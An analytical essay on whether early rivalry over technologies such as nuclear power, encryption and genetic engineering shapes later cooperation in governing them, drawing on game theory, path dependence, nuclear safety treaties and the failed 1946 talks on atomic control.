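# Does early competition over a technology affect later cooperation in governing it?

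## What the question means and what answers are possible

States, companies and scientists have often raced one another to develop a powerful technology and only later tried to agree on rules for it. Scholars disagree about whether the race affects the later attempt. The question has become topical because influential people now propose to govern artificial intelligence in the way earlier technologies were governed. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares four of these technologies: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering.

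The United States and the Soviet Union provide the best-known contrast. In 1946 they negotiated over international control of atomic energy but failed to agree. *Negotiating International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, calls the American plan a dead letter by early 1947. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the signing records that on 26 May 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting defences against missiles and an interim agreement limiting offensive ones. The quarter-century of arms racing in between may have taught both sides what they needed to know before they could sign, or it may have delayed an agreement they could have had sooner. Or perhaps by 1972 each had a large arsenal and a treaty suited them, in which case the history is irrelevant.

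The question is counterfactual. If rivals' earlier competition had been milder, shorter or more open, but their interests and power were the same when they began to negotiate shared rules, would they be more likely, less likely or just as likely to reach rules and keep them? The comparison has to hold interests and power fixed because hostility between two rivals may cause both an early race and a later failure to agree. Earlier competition can affect the talks only if something formed during it remains when the talks begin.

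### Terms

Early competition here means rivals trying to get ahead of one another in a technology before shared rules for it exist. "Early" refers to the lack of rules and has little to do with the technology's age. Rivalry usually continues after rules are introduced. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, but most of the nuclear arms race came later.

A norm is a shared expectation of how members of a group ought to behave. According to the online publication E-International Relations (2018), one of the most cited definitions comes from the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink, whose *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) defines a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior" for actors with a given identity. A norm among molecular biologists may therefore bind nobody in a defence ministry. An institution is a lasting set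 of rules, formal or informal, often with an organisation that applies them. The organisation may continue after those rules have lapsed.

A habit is a way of acting that a person or an organisation repeats without fresh calculation. Habits are harder to observe than norms or institutions because nobody writes them down, but one sign of a competitive habit would be an option that nobody considers. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compares three outcomes: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build and neutralise each other's advantage. It favours building and never mentions the possibility that neither country builds, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. One memorandum cannot establish that the omission was habitual,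 since its writer may have had good grounds for expecting Russia to build.

Capacity for cooperation is the means to reach and keep agreements, as distinct from the wish to do so. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, names one part of it, "recognition and control capabilities", which include the ability to tell whether others are cooperating or defecting. An observer can look for five signs of capacity:

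- Channels, meaning regular ways of reaching the other side. The American and Soviet delegations who produced the 1972 agreements had been talking since November 1969, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC history*.
- Experts whose technical judgement both sides trust.
- Methods of verification, the procedures by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply. In 1972 these were satellites, and each government agreed not to interfere with the other's checking, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) notes.
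- Mandates, meaning the authority of some official or body to negotiate, inspect or enforce.
- Expectations of compliance: how likely each side thinks it is that the other will keep its word. Private papers are better evidence here than speeches.

Willingness to cooperate is separate from the ability to do so. Two governments may have a direct line and excellent satellites but not want a treaty, or badly want one but have no way of checking compliance. Expectations of compliance are hard to place in either category, because a government that expects the other side to cheat will usually also stop wanting to sign.

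The results of cooperation are distinct from the capacity and willingness to cooperate. If an analyst counts the signing of a treaty as proof of capacity, capacity can no longer explain the signing. Evidence of capacity has to predate the agreement or come from failed negotiations in which the parties had the means to cooperate but not the will. Willingness can also change when the government does. Jervis points out that even leaders committed to the status quo cannot bind their successors, so a channel or an inspectorate that survives a change of government may matter more than the goodwill of the people who set it up.

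### Who competes

Different kinds of competition have different lasting results. States that race for a weapon build secret programmes, stockpiles and intelligence services, and they train officials to assume the worst. Firms acquire patents, customers and trade secrets, and then have revenue to defend. Scientists compete for credit for being first, which they can usually claim only by publishing, so even a bitter race tends to add to public knowledge. Technical standards compete for adoption, and the winner stays built into equipment and software that people have already bought.

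The kinds also overlap. Encryption, one of Vermeer's four technologies, set a government against its own country's scientists and firms. In the 1970s academics invented public key cryptography, which made strong encryption practical for civilian use. Officials at the US National Security Agency (NSA), who feared for their ability to read foreign communications, tried and failed to stop public funding of such research. The agency then warned an engineering society that a planned symposium would break arms export rules. In 1979 it changed course and consulted the universities, and the two sides agreed that some security review was legitimate and what its limits should be. But the consultation lapsed. Over the next two decades the government restricted exports of encryption products as munitions, companies came to need those products for banking and commerce, and the consensus dissolved.

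The government largely dismantled the export controls within a few years of a critical 1996 National Academies report. Vermeer describes distrust of the NSA as continuing after that, but the distrust might have a current cause, because the government kept seeking access to encrypted messages by other means. The weak "export-grade" option that designers had written into their standards to satisfy the controls is better evidence of a lasting effect. In 2023, long after the rule that called for weak options was gone, researchers found vulnerabilities connected with that practice in a radio standard that public safety organisations use internationally.

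### Two games

Game theorists use two simple models to explain why parties who would gain from cooperating may fail to do so. In both models, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, at the same time and without a binding agreement.

The prisoner's dilemma goes back to an experiment of early 1950 in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, had a pair of colleagues play it a hundred times in succession. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) defines it by the order of four payoffs: the temptation to defect alone (T) exceeds the reward for mutual cooperation (R), which exceeds the punishment for mutual defection (P), which exceeds the payoff of the "sucker" who cooperates alone (S). With the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1, and with an arms race in mind, the table looks like this (A's payoff comes first):

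| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Building is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both build and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

In the stag hunt, a game based on a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the best outcome for each player.

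| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This game has two equilibria: both players hunt stag, or both hunt hare. In either case, neither gains by switching alone. If A believes that B will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag is worth 4*p* on average and hunting hare is worth 3 for certain, so A should hunt stag only if *p* is above 3/4. Suppose that a history of open dealing would leave each hunter 80% confident that the other will hunt stag, and a history of secrecy 60%. Hunting stag is then worth 3.2 after open dealing and 2.4 after secrecy, so the hunters with the open history hunt stag and the others hunt hare, although the game's payoffs are the same for both pairs.

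In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, no such effect is possible, because defecting gives A a higher payoff whatever A expects the other player to do. The effect becomes possible when the game is repeated. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *d* of another, and that both players cooperate until one defects and then defect for good. Continued cooperation brings each player an expected total of 3/(1 − *d*). Defecting now brings 4 at once and 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation yields at least as much whenever *d* is 1/2 or more. But defection by both players in every round is also an equilibrium, so what they do can depend on what they expect of each other, and their history can shape those expectations.

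Jervis argues that cooperation becomes more likely when its gains rise, when the loss from being exploited falls, when cheating yields less, when mutual hostility does more harm, and when each side more strongly expects the other to cooperate. A past rivalry can clearly change these expectations, but it can also change the payoffs, so history and interests are not entirely separate explanations. Good verification, for instance, reduces the loss from being cheated because the victim finds out in time to respond. The players may also disagree about the payoffs. Opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb thought the American lead was wide enough to survive a Soviet success, while its advocates expected catastrophe.

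### Three answers

One possible answer is that early competition hinders later cooperation. It leaves rivals with distrust, habits of secrecy, and rules and agencies built for winning, all of which persist after the reasons for them have weakened. *Untimely Russia*, a study of Moscow's relations with its neighbours and the West over a millennium, makes a similar argument about diplomacy in general. It attributes recurring friction to ingrained dispositions, above all a quest for equal status, which led to conduct that Western countries often dismissed and that made both sides less secure. This makes the answer somewhat more plausible, but it doesn't show that competition over a technology has the same effect.

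The opposite answer is that early competition helps later cooperation, because rivals learn from it how dangerous the technology is and what the other side will and will not do. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Nye (1987) objected to explaining relations between the superpowers by power alone. He identified learning in five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, problems of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of deterrent forces. The degree of learning varied by area, which is evidence against any claim that rivalry automatically produces learning.

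Early competition may also make no difference to later cooperation. On this view, governments cooperate when their present interests and the balance of power favour it, and whatever they say about shared lessons is bargaining. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) interprets START I, a later Soviet-American treaty on nuclear arms, similarly. American officials presented the treaty as the result of a shared idea, strategic stability, but the article argues that each side had its own version of the idea and used it to advance its own agenda. This is good evidence of self-interest, but it does not rule out an influence of the past, since both governments may have learned the vocabulary, and how to bargain with it, during the earlier rivalry.

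So long as interests stay put, all three answers predict much the same behaviour. They come apart when interests change:

| Early competition... | If interests turn towards agreement | If interests turn against agreement |
|---|---|---|
| hinders | Agreement comes late or stays narrow, and the harshest races leave the longest delays | Agreements break down fast, because old suspicions are ready to hand |
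| helps | Agreement comes quickly, since the rivals already know the dangers and each other | Some contacts and restraints survive for a time |
| makes no difference | Agreement comes at the same pace whatever the history | Agreements lapse at the same pace whatever the history |

A delay in reaching an agreement is weak evidence that earlier competition hindered cooperation, because negotiations take time even between friends. A more useful comparison is between parties with similar interests but different histories of competition, though such pairs are rare. The same race can also produce both distrust, which hinders cooperation, and learning, which helps it. If the two effects roughly cancel, an observer who looks only at whether a treaty followed would conclude that the race had no effect. This is a reason to trace norms, institutions, habits and capacity separately.

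### The cases in outline

The nuclear case mainly involves states. The United States used the first nuclear weapons in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. The IAEA was founded in 1957, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons was signed in 1968, and the Soviet-American agreements came in 1972.

In biology, both scientists and states competed. Researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to decide how to proceed safely. Governments had already opened for signature, in 1972, the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

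The case of the internet also involves technical standards and firms. Researchers in the United States and Britain independently developed its founding ideas between 1961 and 1967, and the details of its basic protocols were published in 1974. In 1995 the US government stopped funding the main research network and transferred the infrastructure to the private sector.

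## Path dependence, tested on the rules for nuclear power

The most general account of how early competition could affect later cooperation is path dependence, a process in which earlier events change which later outcomes are likely, even after the original causes have gone. Railways are a standard example. The economic historian Puffert traces the most common gauge (the distance between rails), 4 feet 8½ inches, to George Stephenson, who knew it from coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it for his steam railways. Engineers have mostly preferred a wider one, but a new line has to match the lines it connects with, and railways almost never replace all their track and rolling stock at once. The gauge has therefore outlasted all the equipment first built for it, and more than half of the world's railway routes now use it.

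The claim that "history matters" is much weaker than a claim of path dependence, and it is nearly always true. For example, a country that built reactors in the 1970s may have old reactors today, which takes no theory to explain. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, warned that broad uses of "path dependence" may amount to no more than this. He reserved the term for processes with increasing returns, in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because the benefits of staying grow relative to those of switching. Showing that a set of rules is path dependent in his sense therefore requires evidence that other rules were possible at the start, and that some mechanism made the chosen ones increasingly hard to abandon. A resemblance between old rules and new ones is not enough, since the same interests may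 have produced both.

### Balls in an urn

A simple model makes the idea of path dependence precise. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls eventually settles at some value, but before the first draw, every value is equally likely.

Suppose the first three draws are red, which happens one time in four (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4). The urn now holds four red balls and one blue. The next draw is red with probability 4/5, which would raise the share of red to 5/6, and blue with probability 1/5, which would lower it to 4/6. The average of these two shares, weighted by their probabilities, is again 4/5. At every later step, the expected share after the next draw likewise equals the current share, so the expected long-run share of red is 4/5. If the urn had started with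 50 balls of each colour, three reds in a row would leave 53 red balls among 103, and the expected long-run share would be 53/103, or about 51%.

Under a different rule, each drawn ball goes back with one of the opposite colour. Three red draws at the start then leave one red ball and four blue. Blue draws become more likely, and each one adds a red ball, so the share of red returns to one half whatever the first draws were.

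| Urn | Contents after three reds | Expected long-run share of red | Chance that red ends with more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with 1 and 1, adds the same colour | 4 red, 1 blue | 4/5 | 15/16 |
| Starts with 50 and 50, adds the same colour | 53 red, 50 blue | 53/103 | about 62% |
| Starts with 1 and 1, adds the opposite colour | 1 red, 4 blue | 1/2 | none: the share settles at one half |

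If rivalry hardened into agencies, doctrines and suspicions, it would reinforce itself, like the urns that add the same colour. Its effect would be largest where few rules and habits already existed, as in nuclear diplomacy in 1945, and much smaller between governments that already had many working agreements. A race that frightened the rivals into seeking limits would instead counteract itself, like the urn that adds the opposite colour.

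In *Path Dependence*, the political scientist Page (2006) used urns like these to distinguish history's effect on single outcomes from its effect on the long-run pattern, which he called the equilibrium. Other writers had not kept the two separate. In early Stuart England, eligible men took turns in elected office, so who held a seat depended on who had held it before, but over the long run each man held it about equally often. Such cases may be common, because a theorem shows that a process with a finite number of possible states always ends in the same long-run pattern if it moves between them by a fixed rule and can get from any state to any other. Anyone who claims that the Cold War permanently changed the rules for reactors therefore has to say which condition fails. The natural answer is that some alternatives can no longer be reached, but Page warns that this is hard to establish,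 because even a very unlikely route back satisfies the condition.

Page also distinguished processes in which the order of events matters from those in which only the events themselves do. In the urn that adds the same colour, three reds followed by a blue leave the same contents as a blue followed by three reds, so the chances for later draws are the same. Page called such a process "phat-dependent", an anagram of "path". Pierson called sequence crucial in the same urn, but he was making a different point, about timing. One extra red ball added at the start raises the expected share of red from 1/2 to 2/3, while the same ball added to an urn of 50 red and 50 blue raises it only to 51/101. When the ball is added matters a great deal, even though the order of past draws adds nothing once one knows what the urn contains. In governing a technology, order may matter in Page's stronger sense as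 well. A safety treaty signed before anyone has built reactors can shape their design, whereas one signed afterwards has to accommodate the designs that exist.

An earlier draft, *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (Page 2005), distinguishes early from recent path dependence. In one of its urn examples, someone draws and replaces balls until the same colour comes up three times in a row, then permanently removes the other colour, so later draws cannot change the result. In another, each added ball is removed after a fixed number of rounds, so only recent draws matter. Today's nuclear safety rules show early path dependence if the first years of the nuclear age settled their form. If the rules mostly reflect the latest accident, they show recent path dependence, and the original competition has little effect on them.

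Increasing returns alone do not prove that another outcome was possible. In the draft, Page gives the example of petrol, steam and electric cars, which all became cheaper and more convenient as more people used them. He thinks petrol's advantage from growth was so large that it would win in every rerun of history. Path dependence also does not require an option to reinforce itself. In Page's four-colour urn, drawing a red ball adds a maroon one and drawing a maroon ball adds a red one, while green and brown support each other in the same way. No colour makes its own next draw more likely, but each pair can crowd out the other. Reactors and the agencies that promote them may support each other in this way.

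### Why rules may be hard to leave

Pierson starts from four conditions that the economist Brian Arthur linked to increasing returns in technologies: high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from doing what others do, and the wish to back the option others are expected to choose. He argues that institutions meet these conditions too, and that politics is especially prone to increasing returns. Much political action succeeds only if many people join in, so people gather behind the option that looks likely to win. Laws bind even those who dislike them, and citizens and organisations invest in skills and relationships that suit the existing laws. People in authority can rewrite rules to increase their own power, turning a small early advantage into a large one. Because politics has no measure as clear as price, mistaken beliefs about what works can last a long time.

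Reversing course is also harder in politics than in a market. A firm with a poor product loses customers to a better one, but a poor political institution seldom faces a rival that can replace it. Politicians who make a change soon face its drawbacks, while the benefits often go to their successors. In 1981 David Stockman, the US budget director, declined to spend political capital on a pension shortfall expected in 2010 because it was "some other guy's problem". Founders also deliberately make institutions hard to change, to bind opponents who may later take office and sometimes themselves.

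Pierson drew most of his examples from domestic politics, and they apply only partly to treaties, because a government can decline to join a treaty in a way that a citizen cannot decline a law. Pierson names international relations as a field where models of competition may be useful. He also concedes that governments sometimes force a switch from one path to another, as Britain did when it adopted metric units, though switching was easy in that case. But the bias towards existing rules is at least as strong between states as within them. A national parliament can usually repeal a statute by majority, but a majority of governments cannot impose a new treaty obligation on a state that refuses to ratify it.

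### The objection from economics

Puffert reproduces an example in which Arthur showed how a worse technique could win. Technique A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who have already adopted it. Technique B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. After thirty adoptions each is worth 13, and after ninety B is worth 31 and A 19. But the first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next, so nobody ever adopts B.

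In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that real markets often behave this way, because if B is better in the long run, its owner can sell it below cost to the first users and recover the loss later. They divided path dependence into three degrees according to the harm involved. The first degree involves no harm. A man who parts his hair on the left on a whim, and does so for life, may have lost nothing. In the second degree, people regret a choice but could not have known better when they made it. The third degree requires an error that people could have avoided with what they knew, or could profitably correct now, and they argued that such an error is very difficult to establish.

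Their best-known target was the QWERTY keyboard, which the economist Paul David had presented as an inferior layout that survived because typists had already learned it. They found that the experiments favouring the rival Dvorak layout were dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6% at most. Puffert accepts much of this but notes that they never addressed David's account of how QWERTY first won, through the schools that taught touch typing on it. He also replies that foresight is usually poor when a technology is new, so a choice may lock in before anyone knows how good the alternatives are. The outcome then still depends on earlier events, even though nobody could have corrected the error at the time.

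The objection is also harder to apply to institutions because, as Pierson points out, no one can patent them. A government that foresaw a better system of nuclear safety in 1957 could not have bought it cheaply and sold it at a profit after Chernobyl. *Path Dependence* (Margolis and Liebowitz, 1998) found no empirical support for claims of inferior lock-in in private markets but noted that less is known about other settings. Its argument therefore doesn't show that treaties escape lock-in, but it does mean that anyone who calls a treaty inefficient should be able to describe a better one that governments could have adopted.

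### Why international rules may start weak and stay narrow

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what he called the dilemma of control. People can still change the course of a young technology, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, builds on this dilemma to explain agreements between states. His argument runs as follows:

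1. When a technology is new, governments don't know what harm it may do, whether it will work at scale or whether it will pay. They reach different estimates of its costs and benefits, and many have no precise preference to bargain over.
2. A few states hold most of the laboratories, infrastructure, patents and expertise. They expect to gain from the technology and resist limits on it. Other states expect to bear its risks, so they want limits or a share of the benefits.
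3. States can therefore agree only on weak measures, such as declarations, recommendations and technical guidelines.
4. Knowledge improves and the technology spreads. Estimates and interests move closer together, and binding rules become possible.
5. Meanwhile the technology has become entangled with companies, ministries, laws and routines, which makes a change of direction expensive. Rabitz calls this sociotechnical lock-in. The early guidelines are part of the tangle, because negotiators build on them when they write binding rules.

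As a result, rules harden without changing much in content. Collingridge's dilemma could arise for a single government with no foreign partners. Rabitz adds the conflict between states that have the technology and states that lack it, and he treats weak early rules as one cause of later rigidity. On his account, waiting for a strong agreement is risky because the technology may be entrenched by the time states can reach one, but a weak early agreement may also limit what they can do later.

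Rivalry is not a step in Rabitz's theory, so friendly states with very unequal laboratories would also begin with weak rules. Competition could still make weak rules more likely if secrecy prolonged the uncertainty or a crash programme widened the gap in capacity, and it could bring on lock-in sooner by speeding up construction. But rivals that offer technology to win over other countries also spread it faster, which by Rabitz's reasoning should make agreement easier. He also acknowledges that scholars of other subjects have often found that inequality helps cooperation, because a few powerful states can set up and maintain rules for everyone.

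Rabitz's example of the early stage is synthetic biology, the design and re-engineering of living things. The World Health Organization has issued non-binding guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes. Meetings under the treaty banning biological weapons have discussed the field without prescribing anything specific, and decisions under the Convention on Biological Diversity mostly restate existing commitments. Research is concentrated in a few industrialised countries and China. Poorer countries ask for technology, a share of the benefits or protection from risks, while the United States has opposed rules that would weaken its companies' intellectual property or impose onerous risk assessments. This fits the first half of the theory, but the second half is still a forecast because Rabitz finds no lock-in in synthetic biology yet.

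### Atoms for Peace

Nuclear power is old enough to test both halves. On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give uranium and other fissionable material to an international agency for peaceful use. *Abridged history of reactor and fuel cycle technologies development* describes this speech, "Atoms for Peace", as promising worldwide use of atomic power and a way to limit its use as a weapon. The proposal also had a Cold War purpose. Two days later Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Russians and still improve its relative position.

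Military competition had already affected which reactors were available to share. The US Navy wanted a reactor for submarines. According to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*, Congress authorised the first nuclear submarine in July 1951 and the navy launched it in January 1954. The article describes the team behind it, led by Admiral Hyman Rickover, as the fastest means of carrying out Eisenhower's vision. The navy's reactor used ordinary water, known as light water, to cool the core. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that this early military work is largely why light water came to dominate civilian power, even though it was reputed to be inferior to other designs. Light water was entrenched by the time its competitors were ready for the market. Di Nucci, in *From Military to Early Civilian Applications*, also traces the civilian industry to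 military research and production, and attributes its success to close integration between industry and government.

This is the best documented link between early competition and later nuclear power, because it includes a mechanism. The navy paid the set-up costs and gained the early experience, which gave light water a head start. It is less certain that the result was an avoidable error. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* claims that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor, even after severe accidents. But that would be an avoidable error, or third-degree path dependence, only if the people choosing reactors in the 1950s had reason to know that another design would prove better. A dominant design can also affect cooperation only indirectly, by determining which machines the rules have to cover and who stands to lose if the rules become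 stricter. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was a Soviet design with a graphite core, from outside the light-water line.

The agency that Eisenhower proposed began in 1957 as the IAEA. At first the Soviet government would take part only if nuclear weapons were banned, but by 1956 it was helping to draft the statute. Under Article II, the agency is to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, so far as it can, that its assistance does not serve any military purpose. The statute also lets the agency write safety standards, but these bind governments only where they use its help or ask it to apply them. Seats on the agency's board go partly to the members most advanced in nuclear technology, so an early technical lead brought lasting influence over the rules.

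A less competitive decade might well have produced the same mandate, only later. Countries without reactors wanted help and had little reason to accept inspectors without it, so a mandate for safeguards had to include promotion. That bargain requires only that the countries giving help have technology the others lack. Superpower rivalry better explains why the offer came in 1953, when neither side knew much about commercial reactors, and why both superpowers then competed to supply research reactors and training abroad. The rivalry may therefore have brought reactors to more countries before any common safety rules existed. It also led the two governments into a common agency fifteen years before they signed their first limits on strategic arms.

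### The safety conventions

Rabitz then traces how the safety rules developed. In 1978 the IAEA issued non-binding safety standards. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, states adopted two treaties within a year, one on giving early notice of an accident and one on helping the affected country. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994 and a convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste in 1997.

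The later rules were binding, but Rabitz argues that their substance was mostly old. The two treaties that followed Chernobyl gave legal form to existing practice and dealt with the aftermath of accidents rather than prevention. The 1994 convention turned existing technical provisions into legal duties, but its arrangements for reporting, review and compliance were weak. Article 6, on reactors that operators cannot make safe, lacks specific obligations and lets a government consider its energy supply and the social and economic effects in deciding when such a reactor must close. Lock-in is visible in this provision, since a country that gets much of its electricity from reactors has more reasons to delay closing them than one that has just begun to build.

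Some of the early history fits the theory less well. States adopted binding conventions on liability for nuclear accidents in 1960 and 1963, when the industry was young and uncertainty was high. These conventions made the plant's operator liable and allowed a cap on the amount, which suited equipment suppliers. Strong early rules were evidently possible where industry wanted them. Inequality between states has also faded less than the theory might suggest. Rabitz counts 32 countries with operating reactors in 2024, but half of those reactors are in China, France and the United States.

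A later episode reverses the pattern he describes. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require that new plants be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time. The same objectives would guide improvements at existing plants. A diplomatic conference in Vienna in February 2015 could not agree on the amendment and instead adopted a non-binding declaration. It repeats much of the Swiss aim for new plants and calls for "reasonably practicable" improvements at existing ones. Rabitz's theory would predict old content in a more binding form, but the conference produced newer content in a non-binding form. The theory does explain why existing plants were so contentious, since a rule that costs little to meet in a reactor still being designed may require expensive work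 on one that has run for thirty years.

Rabitz calls his cases illustrations, chosen as typical examples of a new technology and a mature one, and says that they depend on counterfactual reasoning. For nuclear power, the counterfactual is that states would have created better institutions without lock-in. He cites legal scholars who want stronger monitoring, and some who think that effective safety rules may require an international authority. But their proposals show only that better rules are imaginable. Meeting Liebowitz and Margolis's standard would require evidence that governments free of lock-in would have accepted those rules. Rabitz also treats the fact that change remained gradual after Chernobyl as evidence of lock-in. This reasoning is partly circular, because he also uses lock-in to explain why the changes were gradual. Governments that had never wanted strict rules would have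 behaved in the same way.

### Rivalry, industry and sovereignty

Hostility between the old competitors seems to have had little to do with the failure. Relations between Washington and Moscow were very bad in 2015, a year after Russia had annexed Crimea, yet both governments opposed the Swiss amendment. Each had a large fleet of ageing reactors and an industry that sold reactors abroad, while Switzerland had decided to phase out nuclear power. Countries' positions on the amendment matched the costs they would face more closely than they matched Cold War sides.

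Industry had influenced the rules well before that. Rabitz reports the legal scholar Kamminga's judgement that the safety regime's weaknesses follow directly from the nuclear industry's preferences, on which states had modelled its core elements. This may be a form of path dependence, if subsidies and early orders created companies that then defended rules in their favour. It may also be ordinary lobbying by companies protecting their current interests. If the industry lost its influence, path dependence implies that the rules should stay much the same for a time, because officials, treaties and training have grown up around them, whereas if ordinary lobbying is the explanation, the rules should tighten soon afterwards.

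Governments also guard control of safety for its own sake. The 1994 convention leaves responsibility for a nuclear installation with the state that has jurisdiction over it, and a government might want this even if it had never raced anyone. Euratom, the European atomic community founded in 1957, allows a rough comparison because its members were allies with no arms race among them. They agreed on binding limits for radiation exposure in 1959, but kept reactor safety in national hands until 2009, when they adopted a common binding law on it. The comparison removes military rivalry but not commercial rivalry, since these countries did compete to sell reactors.

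In 2014 Euratom went further and wrote into law an objective close to the one the world conference in Vienna would reject seven months later. Its members had much the same mix of old plants, national regulators and reactor companies as other countries, but they also had a body that could pass binding law by a majority. The conference may therefore have rejected the objective as much because of the procedure for changing treaties as because of the technology.

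Safeguards inspections, the IAEA's other main task, began under the same statute and in the same years of rivalry as its safety rules, but only the safeguards changed much in substance after a shock. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the agency was checking only the sites Iraq had declared. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, and most member states have since accepted it. The largest nuclear powers had strong reasons to want stricter inspections of other countries but few to want stricter rules for their own reactors.

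## Critical junctures, tested on the failed plan for atomic energy in 1946

Path dependence explains why a choice becomes hard to reverse, but not how people came to make it. Political scientists use the term "critical juncture" for a short period in which several outcomes are possible and the one chosen has lasting effects. The failed Soviet-American talks of 1946 on atomic energy may be an example. If the two sides could still have agreed, less secrecy during the war might have led them to do so. If they could not, the cause may have been the wartime competition, or it may have been the two governments' conflicting aims alone.

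### Testing for openness and for lasting effects

*The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture as a period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. To find out whether other outcomes were possible, Capoccia and Kelemen ask what would have followed from a different decision. Under their "minimal-rewrite rule", an analyst considers only options that the decision-makers had, discussed and narrowly rejected, and stops tracing the consequences before other things would have changed. A juncture had lasting effects if the result long outlived the period of choice and the choice itself limited what people could do later.

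An important outcome does not show that a period was open, though analysts often treat it as if it did. A decision can have enormous consequences even if nobody with the power to make it would have decided otherwise. Nuclear weapons have stayed in national hands for eighty years, which makes 1946 look like a turning point but does not show that another outcome was possible. Capoccia and Kelemen warn against the related mistake of counting only periods that produced change. An old arrangement may survive a crisis in which a real alternative came close, and leaving out these near misses biases any comparison. If 1946 was open at all, it was a near miss. The analyst also has to specify which institution was open to change, because a crisis can unsettle one institution and leave a related one intact.

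Capoccia and Kelemen offer a formula as an aid to thought, not for actual scoring:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

Here P₀ is the lowest probability of the eventual outcome just before or during the juncture, P₁ is its probability afterwards, T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time between its end and the outcome. In this example, the outcome is that nuclear weapons are under national control today, and the juncture is the two and a half years up to December 1946. If the outcome was 99% certain by then, and international control had at best a 30% chance, P₀ is 0.70 and the score is about 1.0. With a best chance of 5%, the score is only about 0.14. Counting forty years of consequences instead of eighty lowers the first score only to 0.8, so the result depends far more on the best chance international control had than on how long the effects lasted.

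Some methodologists object that a past event can only have a probability of 1, because it happened. Dunning (2017), in *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures*, replies that people routinely judge the odds of past events. For example, a commander whose mission succeeded still wants to know how close it came to failing. Dunning also cites the sociologist Stanley Lieberson's warning against assuming that effects last. If a case has an 80% chance of staying on its path at each of three independent steps, it has only about a 50% chance of staying on it through all three.

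### From Bohr's proposals to the vote

During the war the United States and Britain built the bomb together without telling the Soviet Union, their ally. Soviet spies were reporting on the project, so Stalin knew about it despite being excluded.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had joined the project alongside British scientists, thought this exclusion dangerous. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet government about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) summarises the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt that July, which called for a full exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some guarantee of common security, but left out how inspection would work and what would happen to existing weapons. Bohr cared most about timing. In a later open letter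 to the United Nations, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, he recalled thinking that early consultation among the wartime allies might create the confidence they would also need for other matters. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he was certain that the alliance would not last in peacetime as things then stood.

Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea on 19 September 1944. Their agreement, published on the website Atomic Archive as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), called for "the utmost secrecy" and enquiries into Bohr's activities ("Tube Alloys" was the project's British code name). Three days later Vannevar Bush, head of the US wartime research office, recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) that Roosevelt had apparently professed ignorance when Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court judge, raised the project's future. That same month Bush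 and his colleague James Conant advised that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy might start an arms race. The alternative was therefore available, and senior people had put it in writing, but it was not close to being adopted because the two leaders who could have adopted it dismissed it outright.

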